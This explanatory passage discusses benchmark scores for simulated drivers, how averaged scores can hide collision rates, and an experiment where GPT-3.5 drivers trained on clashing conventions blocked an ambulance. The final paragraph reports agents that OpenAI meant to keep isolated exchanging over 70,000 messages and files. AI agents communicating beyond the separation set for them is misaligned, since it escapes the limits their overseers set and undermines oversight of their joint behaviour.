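*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports some of the newest published scores. Simulated drivers trained only by driving among copies of themselves scored 0.68. They were least realistic in their speed, their acceleration and the distance they kept from other objects. When the training also rewarded similarity to a small amount of human driving, the score rose to 0.725, and adding more human data hardly changed it. SMART-tiny, a model trained on 52 days of human driving, scored highest at 0.755.

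However, SMART-tiny's drivers collided more often than the self-taught ones and completed fewer of their trips. This can happen because the score is an average of separately calculated measures, so realistic speeds can make up for unrealistic collisions. The interaction measures depend on several vehicles at once, but they are only part of the total. The collision rate itself is a better guide to how often two automated cars would crash.

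Hand-written rules for individual drivers also do fairly well. The traffic simulator SUMO, which moves each vehicle by fixed rules, scored 0.653 on the 2024 version of the benchmark, according to *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025). According to the paper, SUMO ranks below the best learned models but is easier to interpret and needs less computing power. The 2023 winner, *Multiverse Transformer*, scored 0.517, though scores from different years may not be comparable.

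### Drivers trained on different conventions

Human drivers on the same road usually share conventions, which makes their behaviour easier to combine, but AI drivers from different developers might not share them. Hammond and colleagues illustrated the problem with a small experiment on language models. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, which tell drivers to move right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, which they describe as requiring a move left. A third model described simulated scenes to both in which an ambulance approached from behind on a two-lane road. Each driver then chose an action such as "move to right lane".

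The two drivers blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 simulations, although both had the same aim. Pairs of GPT-3.5 models without the special training did so in 2 of 40. The trained models differed from these both in being specialised and in having learned different conventions from each other. Testing pairs of models that had both learned the American rules would show how much of the failure came from the clash of conventions. Hammond and colleagues caution that the experiment is simple and may not reflect real driving, which involves complex sensors and continuous control.

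Separate tests could have predicted the failure if the tester had recorded which side each model moved to for the ambulance. It would then have been obvious that the two would block the road together. If the tester had recorded only whether each model moved aside, they could both have received full marks. Predicting joint behavior from separate tests therefore requires a record of how each model responded, not just whether it passed.

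Predicting how agents behave together also requires knowing how they can influence each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. An analyst who relies on agents being separate by design therefore has to check that they are.
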